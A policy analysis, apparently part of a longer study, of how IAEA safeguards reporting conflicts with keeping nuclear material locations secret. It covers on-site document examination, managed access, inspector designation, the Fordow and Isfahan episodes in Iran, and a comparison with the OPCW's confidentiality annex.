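In the IAEA's *Information Security for Nuclear Security (NST070)*, a table of comments on an earlier draft of the guide, the operators' group ENISS argues that states should regulate nuclear information only to keep it confidential. It says operators should decide how to keep technical data accurate and available because they are responsible for safety. The IAEA replied that a safety system's data falls within the guide's scope because a criminal who tampered with it could cause a nuclear event. It added that the exact classification of information "remains a sovereign decision".

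The draft's list of examples now also includes details of where sensitive information is stored, physically or digitally. A state might therefore protect the location of the server that holds its inventory as well as the inventory itself.

Cuba's comment is directly relevant to states that fear attack. Cuba pointed out that information nobody had thought sensitive might become so later, for example in areas of armed conflict. The agency accepted the general point but left out the reference to armed conflict. Under the draft, states are to re-evaluate their measures "if a previously unknown consequence comes to light". A government at war can still reclassify the location of its uranium, but the guide has no specific advice on doing so.

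### How much secrecy is too much

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure is usually permanent. A state can release a withheld document later if it turns out to be harmless, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have read. A vault may also stay in the same place for decades, so a leak today could help a thief in twenty years. Even imperfect secrecy is useful if it slows a thief down.

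Secrecy also limits what any one employee can give away. According to NTI, insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage case whose details are known. Sharing information only with people who need it for their work is one of the few measures that works against those who already have a pass. The protection is far from complete, because the technician who handles the plutonium has to know where it is.

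The IAEA's 2015 guide warned that overclassification, meaning stricter protection than the information needs, wastes money, can conflict with transparency, and could make classification "less meaningful" to the people who use it. If every document in the office is marked "confidential", staff may stop taking the label seriously. The 2025 draft keeps the first two warnings but drops the third, though it seems useful.

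The draft warns that withholding design information can lead engineers to make mistakes, but its incentives favour secrecy. It recommends penalties for unauthorised disclosure and cautious handling of anything not yet classified. An official therefore risks more by marking too little information as sensitive, which might lead to prosecution, than by marking too much, which will probably only inconvenience colleagues.

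The definition is also broad, since almost any fact about a nuclear site "could" help an attacker. The catch-all clause in the American definition, in the eCFR, is narrower because it requires a significant increase in the risk. The guide's example of "restricted" information includes facts that would put the government at a disadvantage in policy negotiations. That may be a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it is unrelated to protecting plutonium from theft.

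Critics worry most that secrecy will hide poor security. An operator with broken alarms has a good security reason not to disclose them and an equally strong wish to avoid embarrassment, so outsiders cannot easily tell why it keeps quiet. NTI describes a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, an American nuclear weapons test site, who in 2017 reported sexual assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. That case was not about classification, but it shows that a security force can have serious problems that outsiders learn of only when an employee takes a personal risk.

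One remedy is to let a few trusted outsiders review security. Since 1996 the IAEA has organised more than 100 missions in which foreign experts review a country's physical protection, over half of them since 2011. The experts can see a broken alarm without the public learning which one it is. This probably works better than publishing everything or trusting every operator, but a mission takes place only if the state asks for one, so a government with something to hide can avoid review. Under a safeguards agreement, by contrast, it has to admit inspectors.

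## Where the two sets of rules meet

The IAEA asks states for details of their nuclear plants and also advises them on how to keep those details secret. Every state with a plant has to fill in the agency's design questionnaire, and the IAEA's 2025 draft guide on information security lists that questionnaire among the documents that typically need to be kept confidential. A state can meet the requirement and follow the advice by showing the completed questionnaire to inspectors and few others.

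The two sets of rules can therefore apply to the same document without conflicting. They do conflict when inspectors need the same information that would help a thief, because every extra copy of it adds some risk. When inspectors need to see something else in the same building, the state can show them that and cover what a thief could use.

### Seven kinds of information

The table applies this test to a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The third column follows IAEA guidance.

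| Information | Do safeguards require it? | Does security guidance protect it? | What would a thief gain? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site address | Yes | Usually not | Almost nothing that an online map does not show | Apparent |
| Building use | Yes, for every building on a declared site | Yes, if it shows where material is | Which building to aim for | Partly real |
| Storage area | Yes | Yes | Which room to enter, with no time lost searching | Real |
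| Quantity and form | Yes, in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes | Whether the theft is worthwhile, and how much processing remains | Real |
| Facility layout | Yes, where it concerns nuclear material | Yes, for places that could hold material | A route in and out, and the barriers along it | Real, but easier to manage |
| Shipment timing | Yes, for larger international transfers | Yes | When the material will be outside its vault | Partly real |
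| Guards and alarms | No | Yes | How many people to overcome, which sensors to defeat and how long help will take | Apparent |

Few governments try to hide a nuclear site's address. The standard Subsidiary Arrangements allow the agency to publish a list of a state's nuclear facilities with their names and locations, according to the IAEA's guidance for states. Details about guards and alarms need to stay secret, but inspectors have no use for them.

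The two sets of rules come into serious conflict over the storage area and its contents. One purpose of a routine inspection is to verify the "location, identity, quantity and composition" of all material under safeguards. The draft security guide treats almost the same facts as sensitive. The state cannot resolve this conflict by rounding its figures, because the material balance would no longer work.

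Measurement accuracy raises the same problem less obviously. The agency's technical conclusion for each material balance area gives the amount of material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure. The draft guide advises confidentiality for data that reveal how sensitive a plant's measurements are, or how large a discrepancy would raise an alarm. An employee who knew that a plant investigates only discrepancies above 500 g would know to steal less than that.

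Building use is a milder case. A site map alone is harmless, but the Additional Protocol also requires a description of every building. Most entries will be for ordinary buildings, such as a canteen or a paint store, but a reader can rule those out to work out which building holds the plutonium.

The two sets of rules overlap on shipment timing only for imports and exports above one effective kilogram, since the state gives advance notice of no others. This threshold still covers nearly every Category I import or export of HEU. A shipment's effective kilograms equal its uranium-235 in kilograms times the enrichment. The smallest Category I shipment of HEU, 5 kg of uranium-235 at 20% enrichment, therefore comes to 5 × 0.20 = 1 effective kilogram, and any larger or more enriched Category I shipment is over the threshold. Every Category I import or export of plutonium is also over it, because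 Category I starts at 2 kg and one effective kilogram of plutonium is 1 kg.

So the state must notify the IAEA in advance of practically every export that a thief would most like to intercept, though it need not disclose the route or the escort. Domestic shipments are less of a problem because the state normally reports them afterwards.

Small holdings are an exception in the other direction. A laboratory that normally uses 900 g of plutonium is in Category II, so it needs fairly strong protection, but the simpler reporting rules apply because it stays below one effective kilogram.

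### Reading sensitive designs on site

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 gives states a way to protect plant layouts. If a state regards some design information as "being of particular sensitivity", the IAEA must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state does not have to send it to the IAEA, provided that inspectors can readily examine it again there.

The document normally stays at the plant under an IAEA seal. When inspectors need it, they open it, compare it with the building and seal it again before they leave. The state avoids having a copy abroad, and the seal should show the agency whether anyone could have altered the document since the last visit.

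This arrangement covers only design information, so a state cannot use paragraph 8 to keep its plutonium figures out of the accounting reports it sends to Vienna. It can, however, keep the exact location separate from those figures. A report in Vienna might show 40 kg of plutonium in a certain material balance area, while the drawing that shows the exact room stays at the plant. A thief who obtained the report would still have to search the building. The separation helps much less if the whole area is a single vault.

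The Additional Protocol applies a similar principle to electronic data. The agency may send data from its cameras and instruments to headquarters, but the arrangements must take account of the need to protect design information the state considers particularly sensitive.

American regulations set out a procedure for applying paragraph 8. *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, part of the safeguards rules in 10 CFR Part 75, lets a company ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to send particularly sensitive information to the IAEA. The information must be something the company customarily holds in confidence, and the request must identify the document or passage and give full reasons.

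The NRC weighs those reasons, including any harm to the company's competitive position, against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect confidential information. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where the document stays readily available to inspectors.

The regulation treats secrecy from the public and secrecy from the IAEA as separate matters. A company that has asked the NRC to withhold a document from the public must make a specific request if it also wants to withhold it from the IAEA. The NRC can grant the first request and refuse the second. That seems sensible, since most sensitive documents would be dangerous if a thief had them but not if an inspector did. Keeping a document within the country doesn't guarantee its secrecy either. In 2009 the American government accidentally published a draft of its own declaration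 to the IAEA.

### The Fordow pages

An arrangement of this kind can easily fail, as one did in Iran in 2025. On 14 May, IAEA inspectors visited Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and used some pages of the plant's design questionnaire. They should have returned the pages to the agency's working place at the plant after the inspection, but they took them to Vienna.

The agency gave the pages back to the Iranian authorities on 26 May, twelve days after the inspection. The next day it wrote to Iran that it regretted the oversight and had returned the pages at the earliest opportunity after noticing it.

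Iran objected in a letter of 14 August. By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, Iran wrote that the actions of the two inspectors "constitute a breach of certain provisions" of its safeguards agreement. It also objected to their continued designation, meaning it would no longer accept them as inspectors.

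The agency called this decision unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior, but said that nothing in them compromised the plant's security and that the incident "did not involve any breach of confidentiality".

Iran alleged a breach of the agreement, but the agency denied a narrower charge, a breach of confidentiality. If confidentiality means keeping information from outsiders, the agency seems to have the better case. Its report gives no sign that anyone outside the agency read the pages, or that the pages helped anyone plan the attacks.

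But a state keeps documents at a plant partly to avoid relying on the agency to look after them elsewhere, and Iran had to rely on the agency for twelve days. The agency's report does not mention whether Iran had formally asked for the documents to be examined on its premises under paragraph 8, though the need to leave the pages at the plant suggests an arrangement of that kind. If Iran had asked, the inspectors broke the arrangement even if nobody else read the pages.

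The timing makes Iran's complaint look at least partly political. The agency told Iran about the mistake in May, but its report records no objection until August. That same day, Iran proposed new terms requiring the agency to request inspections of undamaged plants case by case. But a government probably sees a description of a plant's interior as more dangerous after the plant has been bombed.

The mistake was ordinary. The design questionnaire was on paper, and two people left with some of its pages. Someone counting the pages at the exit might have noticed the same day.

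### Managed access

A state can request managed access to protect what inspectors might see inside a building, in addition to the documents protected by paragraph 8. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows such requests to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state can tell the agency in its declarations where it may want managed access. When it makes a request, it and the agency have to agree on how the visit will work.

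In the IAEA's own example, which is about safety, the state chooses a route that keeps inspectors away from dangerous areas but still lets them understand what the building is for.

The same approach can work for security. Suppose a state has declared a building as its guard headquarters, and inspectors want to know whether it hides a small enrichment workshop. The state could switch off the alarm displays, lock away the duty rosters and cover the weapons racks. Inspectors could still walk through the building, use radiation detectors and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. They would learn whether anyone had enriched uranium there, but not how quickly the guards could respond to an attack.

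Managed access is much less useful in a plutonium store, because inspectors need to find out how much plutonium is there. The state can cover the cable runs and keep inspectors out of the alarm station, but eventually it has to let them count and measure the containers.

A state without an Additional Protocol in force cannot rely on Article 7. Iran, for example, stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors on routine inspections may consult the operator's records but may visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed for each plant. This also keeps them away from many security details, but makes them less likely to find something unexpected in a neighbouring building.

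### Consent to individual inspectors

States also have some control over who sees the information. Before an official can inspect a country, the head of the agency sends that country's government the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. Under the model agreement, the state has 30 days to reply. Under the Additional Protocol, it has three months, and a state that doesn't reply is treated as having accepted. A state can also withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose somebody else.

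The security case for this right is fairly strong. Governments check the background of employees who work near plutonium, and it would be odd if they had to admit a foreign inspector to the same room without any chance to object. A state might have good reason to suspect that a particular inspector works for an intelligence service but be unable to reveal its evidence. The model agreement does not require it to give a reason for objecting.

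A state can also use the right to punish the agency or its members. According to Axios' *IAEA* (2023), Iran withdrew the designation of several senior inspectors in September 2023. They made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. The head of the IAEA said they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He conceded that the agreement "formally permitted" the withdrawal, but condemned it as a direct and severe blow to the agency's ability to inspect.

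Iran defended such withdrawals in a June 2025 note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called them a "sovereign prerogative" and said it made them because three European states had taken political action against it on the Board of Governors, and it could not fully trust inspectors from those states. It offered to accept new inspectors. It also pointed out that 125 inspectors worked in the agency's Iran office at the end of 2024, so losing a few could hardly cripple the work.

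The headcount does not really address the agency's complaint, which was about experience. An inspector who has spent years in enrichment plants may notice an odd pipe that a newcomer would miss. Iran's explanation also has little to do with protecting information, unless one assumes the inspectors reported to their own governments. Under the model agreement, the head of the agency can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections. But a state that removes a few experts at a time and accepts replacements may never clearly reach that point.

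### The national security exclusion

Nuclear-weapon states can go further and keep inspectors out of some facilities altogether. The United States' voluntary agreement, for example, excludes facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance. Its Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion that also covers locations and information connected with such activities. The United States itself decides what falls under these exclusions.

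Part 75 reflects this difference. A company whose request under the paragraph 8 procedure succeeds must still let inspectors read the document in the United States. A separate clause lets the NRC decide, at a company's request or on its own initiative, that certain information will neither go to the IAEA nor be available for examination. The decision must be consistent with the safeguards agreements. The clause covers descriptions of plants and other locations, but not accounting reports.

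The exclusion weakens verification very little. The NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so an inspector who found a weapons workshop there would not have uncovered a violation.

In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the same right would defeat the purpose of inspections. A government secretly building a bomb would certainly consider the project a matter of national security, and could exclude the building inspectors most needed to find. The model agreement therefore has no such exclusion, and the state needs an arrangement with the agency even for submarine fuel.

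### What a cheating state could do with these limits

On-premises examination, managed access and consent to inspectors all give a non-nuclear-weapon state some control over inspections, and a state that was diverting material would try to use that control. It could describe an incriminating drawing as particularly sensitive, screen off a suspicious room and refuse the inspector most likely to understand it. It could also cite "unusual circumstances", which under the model agreement can justify extended limits on access. The IAEA's examples of such circumstances are a natural disaster and a nuclear accident.

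The drafters foresaw this and tied each limit to a duty. Sensitive drawings must remain available, and the state must accept other inspectors in place of those it refuses. In unusual circumstances, the state and the agency must promptly find another way for the agency to do its job, and the head of the agency must report the arrangement to the Board. Managed access must still let the agency do what is needed to give credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

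The Additional Protocol is strictest about places on a declared nuclear site, where the state must let inspectors in, although it may manage what they see. If a state cannot give access to a declared factory or research laboratory outside a nuclear site, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay. A state that cannot allow environmental sampling at a place it has not declared can offer an adjacent location instead.

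Time limits make it harder for a government to hide evidence while it negotiates access. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol, but during an inspection it can ask to see another building on the same site on two hours' notice or sometimes less. A government could probably move some documents in that time, but removing every trace of uranium would be much harder. The agency notes that its samples may reveal past use of nuclear material in a building.

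These duties do not settle who decides whether inspectors have seen enough. The state controls access to its sites, but the agency draws its own conclusions. If the agency cannot get an answer, the Board can find, without proof of diversion, that the agency is unable to verify that there has been none, and can report the case to the UN Security Council. The Board made this finding about Iran on 12 June 2025.

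Such a finding gives a state a reason to avoid secrecy, but it does not reveal where the uranium is. The objection that these limits help cheats is therefore fairly weak for a single building on a declared site, where inspectors can usually get an answer from samples and detectors even if a few screens are covered. The objection is stronger when a state refuses inspectors, because equipment cannot fully replace an expert. It is strongest when a state stops cooperating altogether, since the alternatives all depend on the state's help.

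On-premises examination also has a weakness in that situation, because when the agency loses access to the plant, it loses access to the documents kept there. From 13 June until at least early September 2025, the only safeguarded facility in Iran its inspectors could enter was the Bushehr power plant. They presumably could no longer consult the pages they had taken from Fordow by mistake and returned on 26 May.

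## The IAEA's duty of confidentiality and how it handles data

A sensitive drawing can stay at the plant under seal, but most of what a state declares goes to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors and analysts read it there, and some of it reaches the governments on the Board of Governors. The IAEA promises every state to keep this information confidential, and has made the promise more detailed several times since 1957. But the promise binds only the agency and its staff, not the other people who see the information.

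### The duty and its exceptions

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. It also forbids them to take instructions from any government. The drafters seem to have worried mainly about commercial spying, since a company that let foreign engineers into its plant risked losing its designs to a competitor. Later texts kept this emphasis. The location of a plutonium store is hardly an industrial secret, so to be covered it has to count as "other confidential information".

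INFCIRC/66, the safeguards rules of the 1960s, extended the duty from individual employees to the agency itself. In the version reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the agency may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with three exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. The Board may decide to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. The agency may publish anything further only if all the states directly concerned agree.

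Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement keeps the exception for staff and the Board but is stricter about publication. The Board may publish only summarised information on nuclear material, and only if the states concerned agree. Under the older rules, it could publish a summary without their agreement. One likely reason is that a summary used to cover a few supplied reactors, whereas under a comprehensive agreement it covers a country's whole civilian stock.

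States can agree in advance to let the agency publish some information. According to the IAEA's guidance for states, the standard arrangements let it publish a list of a country's facilities and the approximate total amounts and types of material under safeguards in that country. A reader could not tell from these how much plutonium each plant holds, unless the country has only one plant.

Information can also leave the agency in a way that paragraph 5 does not mention. After a finding like the one on Iran in June 2025, the Board reports under Article XII.C of the Statute to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, without needing the state's consent.

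The agency also reports back to the state it has inspected. It sends the national authority a statement on each inspection within 60 days and another on each material balance, but does not write directly to the company that runs the plant. Twice a year it tells each state which of its reported transfers have no matching report from the other country. An exporting state may therefore learn that the importing state's figures are missing or different, which reveals a little about that country.

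The exception for the Board is the most important one, and it has two weaknesses. Paragraph 5 limits what the Board may receive to what is "necessary" but does not specify who decides this. The paragraph also binds only the agency. A government on the Board is not a party to another state's safeguards agreement, so it would not breach that agreement by showing a report to a journalist.

### How governments negotiated Article 15

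The Additional Protocol would give the agency much more information, and many governments wanted better protection for it in return. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces this debate through the records of Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997. The first draft from the Secretariat, the agency's staff, had no article on confidentiality. The Secretariat later added one sentence promising a "stringent regime".

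Japan objected in July 1996 that the sentence provided no mechanism. It pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality, with principles, measures and procedures. The Secretariat agreed that the article should be more explicit but did not want practical measures in the protocol, because it would have to keep improving and updating them.

Other governments wanted stronger guarantees. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the protocol to specify the agency's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret. Brazil wanted the agency and the harmed state to pursue the individuals responsible by all available means. South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the rules. The final text includes none of these proposals.

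Article 15 includes most of Japan's outline. It requires the agency to maintain a stringent regime against disclosure, with general principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The United Kingdom wanted to remove a phrase about information acquired under the protocol, but Germany, Iran, the United States and others kept it so that the same rules would cover data from both the older agreements and the new protocol.

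The Secretariat described its confidentiality regime to the Board in February 1997, in document GOV/2897. The Board generally endorsed it in March, asked for additions, and approved the model protocol on 15 May. Further papers on the regime followed in November 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2002. According to an IAEA account of the protocol's drafting, the Board wanted strict confidentiality to apply to "the entire verification process" as well as to the information received.

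The Secretariat was probably right about flexibility, since computer security rules from 1997 would be of little use today. But a government that reads Article 15 learns only what subjects the rules cover, and the public cannot learn much more. The IAEA's 2016 guidance describes "a comprehensive system of classification and access controls" in a single sentence and refers readers to a 2010 briefing on a website for member states for details. Secrecy about some security measures is reasonable, but outsiders largely have to trust the agency's own account of how well the system works.

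Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty under paragraph 5. Iran has since alleged that leaks are routine.

### Markings, staff and computers

The agency classifies documents by sensitivity. In 2009, the White House gave the IAEA classification of the American declaration under the Additional Protocol as "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". The word "highly" suggests there is at least one lower level. Reports to the Board can carry the label "For official use only".

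These labels have limited force outside the agency, so they do little to protect the copy of a document that a state keeps at home. According to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the IAEA marking on the American draft had no legal significance in the United States. An official who received the draft needed an American marking to know how to handle it.

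Paragraph 5 limits access within the agency to staff who need the information for their safeguards duties. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) sets out their personal obligations. Employees swear or promise to carry out their functions with "loyalty, discretion and conscience" and to take no instructions from any government. They may not pass unpublished information to any person or government, except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's permission, and they may never use it for private gain. These obligations continue after they leave.

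IAEA employees often leave after a few years. The 1975 regulations keep permanent staff to a minimum and limit other appointments to five years at a time, though the Director General can renew them. The agency can also borrow employees on secondment. New recruits bring recent experience from industry and government laboratories. But an inspector who has learned the layout of a foreign enrichment plant may soon return home and seek work from a government that wants that information. The lifelong duty of secrecy still applies, though the agency has little means of checking whether former employees comply.

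The agency also has to protect its data from the state it is inspecting. If a government could read the inspectors' notes, it would know what they had missed. States must therefore give the agency's equipment, documents and data immunity from search and confiscation. Under Article 14 of the Additional Protocol, they must also permit and protect communications between inspectors and headquarters. After consulting the state, the agency may use satellite links or other systems that are not in use in the country.

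The agency's newer surveillance cameras encrypt and digitally sign their images before sending them. Encryption stops anyone who intercepts an image from viewing it, while the signature reveals whether anyone has altered it. The inspectors rely mainly on the signature, since a host state usually knows what its own plant looks like, and the state benefits more from the encryption. Analysts in Vienna work with safeguards data on an internal network separate from the ordinary office system.

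These measures are meant to stop hackers and eavesdroppers. They cannot stop a person with legitimate access from repeating a document's contents, and encryption no longer helps once the agency has reported a fact to 35 governments.

### Penalties for a leak and remedies for the state

The Director General can dismiss an employee whose conduct falls short of the required integrity. For permanent staff, a special advisory board must first consider the case. The 1975 regulations also mention summary dismissal. The threat of dismissal may deter employees who hope to stay at the agency, but it does not apply to former inspectors.

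Criminal prosecution is harder, partly because IAEA employees have legal immunity. The Director General can waive it, consulting the Board where appropriate. If the Director General is the suspect, the Board decides. Even after a waiver, a prosecutor needs a national law that makes the leak a crime. In 1996, Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors. Germany's proposal would have solved part of the problem by bringing such leaks under each member's own secrecy laws.

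Article 15 requires procedures for breaches but leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide who investigates and what happens next. The agency may well have been right to deny that the Fordow incident breached confidentiality, but it was judging its own conduct. South Korea's commission would have let Iran put the question to someone other than the agency.

A state that believes the agency has harmed it can first ask for consultations or take the question to the Board. If that fails, it can demand arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and these two choose a third as chair. If a side has not appointed an arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. At least two of the three arbitrators must agree on a decision, which is binding.

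Paragraph 17 of the model agreement provides for claims over damage that results from safeguards, and the Secretariat told Committee 24 that it applied to a breach of the agency's international obligations. But the paragraph excludes damage from a nuclear incident, so if a saboteur used a leaked plan to release radiation from a plant, the worst of the damage might not be covered.

The state would also have trouble proving that the agency was the source of the leak. Its own ministries, the plant's operator and perhaps a supplier will have had much of the same information, as will any government that read about it in a Board report. Even a state that won might receive only money, because no tribunal can restore the secrecy of a location once it has been disclosed. Member states fund the agency, so the state would probably be paying a small part of its own compensation.

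Arbitration is not available for disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion, or over the Board's response to that finding. A state under such a finding therefore probably could not challenge the Board's demands for detailed reports before a tribunal.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons sites much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones. The rules Japan cited as a model are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table compares them with the IAEA's published rules.

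| Question | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the rules? | A general duty in each agreement, with details in a regime that the Board approves | An annex to the treaty, with further detail in a separate policy |
| Who may label information confidential? | Neither model agreement specifies | The state it came from, or the Director-General |
| Who receives a state's declarations? | Staff who need them, and the Board as far as necessary | All parties to the convention, routinely |
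| Must other governments protect what they receive? | Not under the model agreements | Yes, at the level of confidentiality set for it |
| How long does staff secrecy last? | Without limit | Without limit, plus a signed agreement that runs for five years after employment |
| Must the organisation investigate an alleged leak? | It must have a procedure | Yes, promptly, if a state makes the allegation |
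| Is the organisation liable? | A state can bring a claim under international law | No, but a commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation |

The annex also requires each job description to specify what confidential information the employee may see. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before any employee gets access to confidential information about it, even one who will never visit the country. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to the convention. Staff must, as far as verification allows, handle and store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, so a stolen file might reveal what a site holds but not where it is.

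The OPCW (1997) set out its classification system in a separate policy on confidentiality. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), the classification level depends partly on how much damage a disclosure could do and partly on how much advantage it could give a particular person or state. The second test is useful for a list of locations, which might be extremely valuable to one reader even if most have no interest in it.

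A state's declarations circulate more widely under the chemical convention than under nuclear safeguards. Parties to the chemical convention receive each other's declarations so that they can judge compliance for themselves, and they need detailed handling rules because so many governments hold copies. An IAEA member normally does not see other members' accounting reports. For a fact as dangerous as the location of a plutonium store, limiting the number of readers is probably a better protection than improving the handling rules.

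The annex is clearly better on what governments must do with the information they receive, and on investigations, because the OPCW must investigate when a state alleges a breach. It is worse on compensation, because it rules out liability for leaks by OPCW staff, whereas a harmed state can at least bring a claim against the IAEA, though its chances are poor.

### The Isfahan tunnels

The IAEA can lawfully send the location of a uranium store outside the agency, as a case from Iran shows. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted resolution GOV/2025/71, which asked the Director General to report on Iran's uranium before each quarterly meeting. The reports were to include "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" and to go to the Security Council as well. Paragraph 5 allows the Board only necessary information, but in this case the Board itself decided that it needed the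 locations.

By then the agency had little recent information to give. Its inspectors had not been inside the bombed plants since the attacks of June 2025. Its staff could still study commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. On 6 February 2026 the agency wrote to Iran about the traffic and asked to inspect the parts of the complex that belonged to four declared facilities.

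Three weeks later, on 27 February, the IAEA described this exchange in its report to the Board and the Security Council. The report identified the tunnel complex as a place where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and up to 60%. It also gave the agency's estimate of Iran's whole enriched stock on 13 June 2025, which came to 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process:

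| Enrichment | Uranium in hexafluoride |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

An annex listed Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities by city. The report did not give the amount of uranium in the tunnels, and the agency said it could provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or location. Readers therefore learned where some of the most sensitive material had been and that vehicles had been coming and going nearby, but not whether the material was still there.

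The report was marked "For official use only", but the press had it the same day. Strikes on Iran began the next day, 28 February. The Board lifted the restriction on 4 March, five days after the contents became public.

This sequence does not show that the report caused the strikes or helped anyone choose a target. Diplomats had already named the site. Iran had told the agency on 6 February that the tunnel complex had come under "illegal military attacks", so earlier attackers evidently knew where it was. Governments also seldom plan a military campaign overnight. At most, the report lent the agency's authority to a location that others already knew and added the observation about vehicles, which anyone could have made by buying the same images.

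The leak to the press probably mattered less than the official distribution. The United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, was entitled to the report because it sits on both the Board and the Security Council. Tighter rules for IAEA staff would have made no difference, because the Director General was doing what the Board had asked.

It is also unclear whether the official release on 4 March complied with paragraph 5, which lets the Board publish summarised information if the state agrees. The national totals could count as a summary, but a named tunnel complex is hard to describe as one, and the published report does not mention whether Iran agreed. The Board's best defence is probably its finding of June 2025, which allowed it to report the case to every member and the United Nations and so left little to keep confidential.

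### More publication or less

Iran had complained about disclosures long before this. *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information* (2021), a report by Iran's official news agency, IRNA, covers remarks by the spokesman of the country's atomic energy organisation. He said that the IAEA routinely released confidential information and letters, and that Iran would review its dealings with the IAEA if this did not stop, though work under the safeguards agreement would continue.

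Iran's complaint has some merit. If each confidential report appears in the newspapers within hours, marking it confidential does little to protect it, and a state has less reason to volunteer more than the law requires. But much of what Iran objects to seems to be reporting to the Board, which paragraph 5 permits. The Board needs this reporting to judge whether a state is complying. A state in breach of its obligations also has an interest in keeping the evidence confidential.

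Some critics think the agency discloses too little. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, examined the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the agency gives the Board each year. The public receives a shorter statement with the overall conclusions. The think tank found that even the Board's fuller report had become less informative about whether inspectors were meeting their goals.

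The edition for 2000 covered 276 facilities with plutonium, HEU or other material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. Inspectors fully met their goal for checking quantities at 88% of these facilities, and their goal for checking on time at 85%. The report also analysed the reasons for each failure without naming the plant or the country. The 2010 edition combined the results for the two goals into one figure and no longer reported separately on weapon-usable material. The 2015 edition gave the number of inspections and days of work but not whether inspectors met their goals.

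FDD accepts that the agency must protect confidential information, and attributes some of the change to new inspection methods. Its case is still good, because the figures for 2000 showed governments how well the agency was doing its job and would have been almost useless to someone planning a theft or an air strike. Dropping them protected very little sensitive information and made the agency harder to hold to account.

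Even anonymous statistics can point to particular countries when the numbers are small. One row in the 2010 report covered enrichment plants in states without an Additional Protocol. Inspectors had evaluated eight and met their objectives at six. Few countries had enrichment plants but no protocol, so an informed reader could reasonably guess where inspectors had not met their objectives. Combining that row with another would have prevented this.

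Another objection to secrecy is that officials sometimes protect information that has already proved harmless. *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, a post on the Federation of American Scientists website, criticised the auditors for endorsing the "sensitive" label on the American declaration after its accidental publication had caused no damage. The complaint is reasonable for that document, but one harmless release is weak evidence that other releases would be harmless.

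These disputes are easier to settle if one separates information about the agency's performance from information about where material is stored. Governments and the public have a strong claim to know how often inspectors meet their goals, but a much weaker claim to know where the uranium is. A rule in the OPCW's annex could help. It requires staff, if necessary, to turn the contents of an inspection report into "less sensitive forms" before sending it outside the organisation and the inspected state.

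Under such a rule, the February report might have mentioned vehicles at "a declared storage site" without naming Isfahan. But Board members had to decide how seriously to take Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, and traffic at a named tunnel that had held 60% enriched uranium is more persuasive than traffic at an unnamed site. The name also allowed them to check the site against their own satellite images. As a compromise, the IAEA could let Board members read the name in a secure room without taking a copy away. The Board would have to agree to this, and in November 2025 it asked for the locations in the report itself.

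## Disclosures of safeguards data and the harm they did

The best-documented disclosure of safeguards data was an accident. In May 2009 the US Government Printing Office, which prints documents for Congress, posted on its public website a 266-page draft of the first declaration the United States had prepared under the Additional Protocol. The United States had not yet submitted the declaration to the IAEA.

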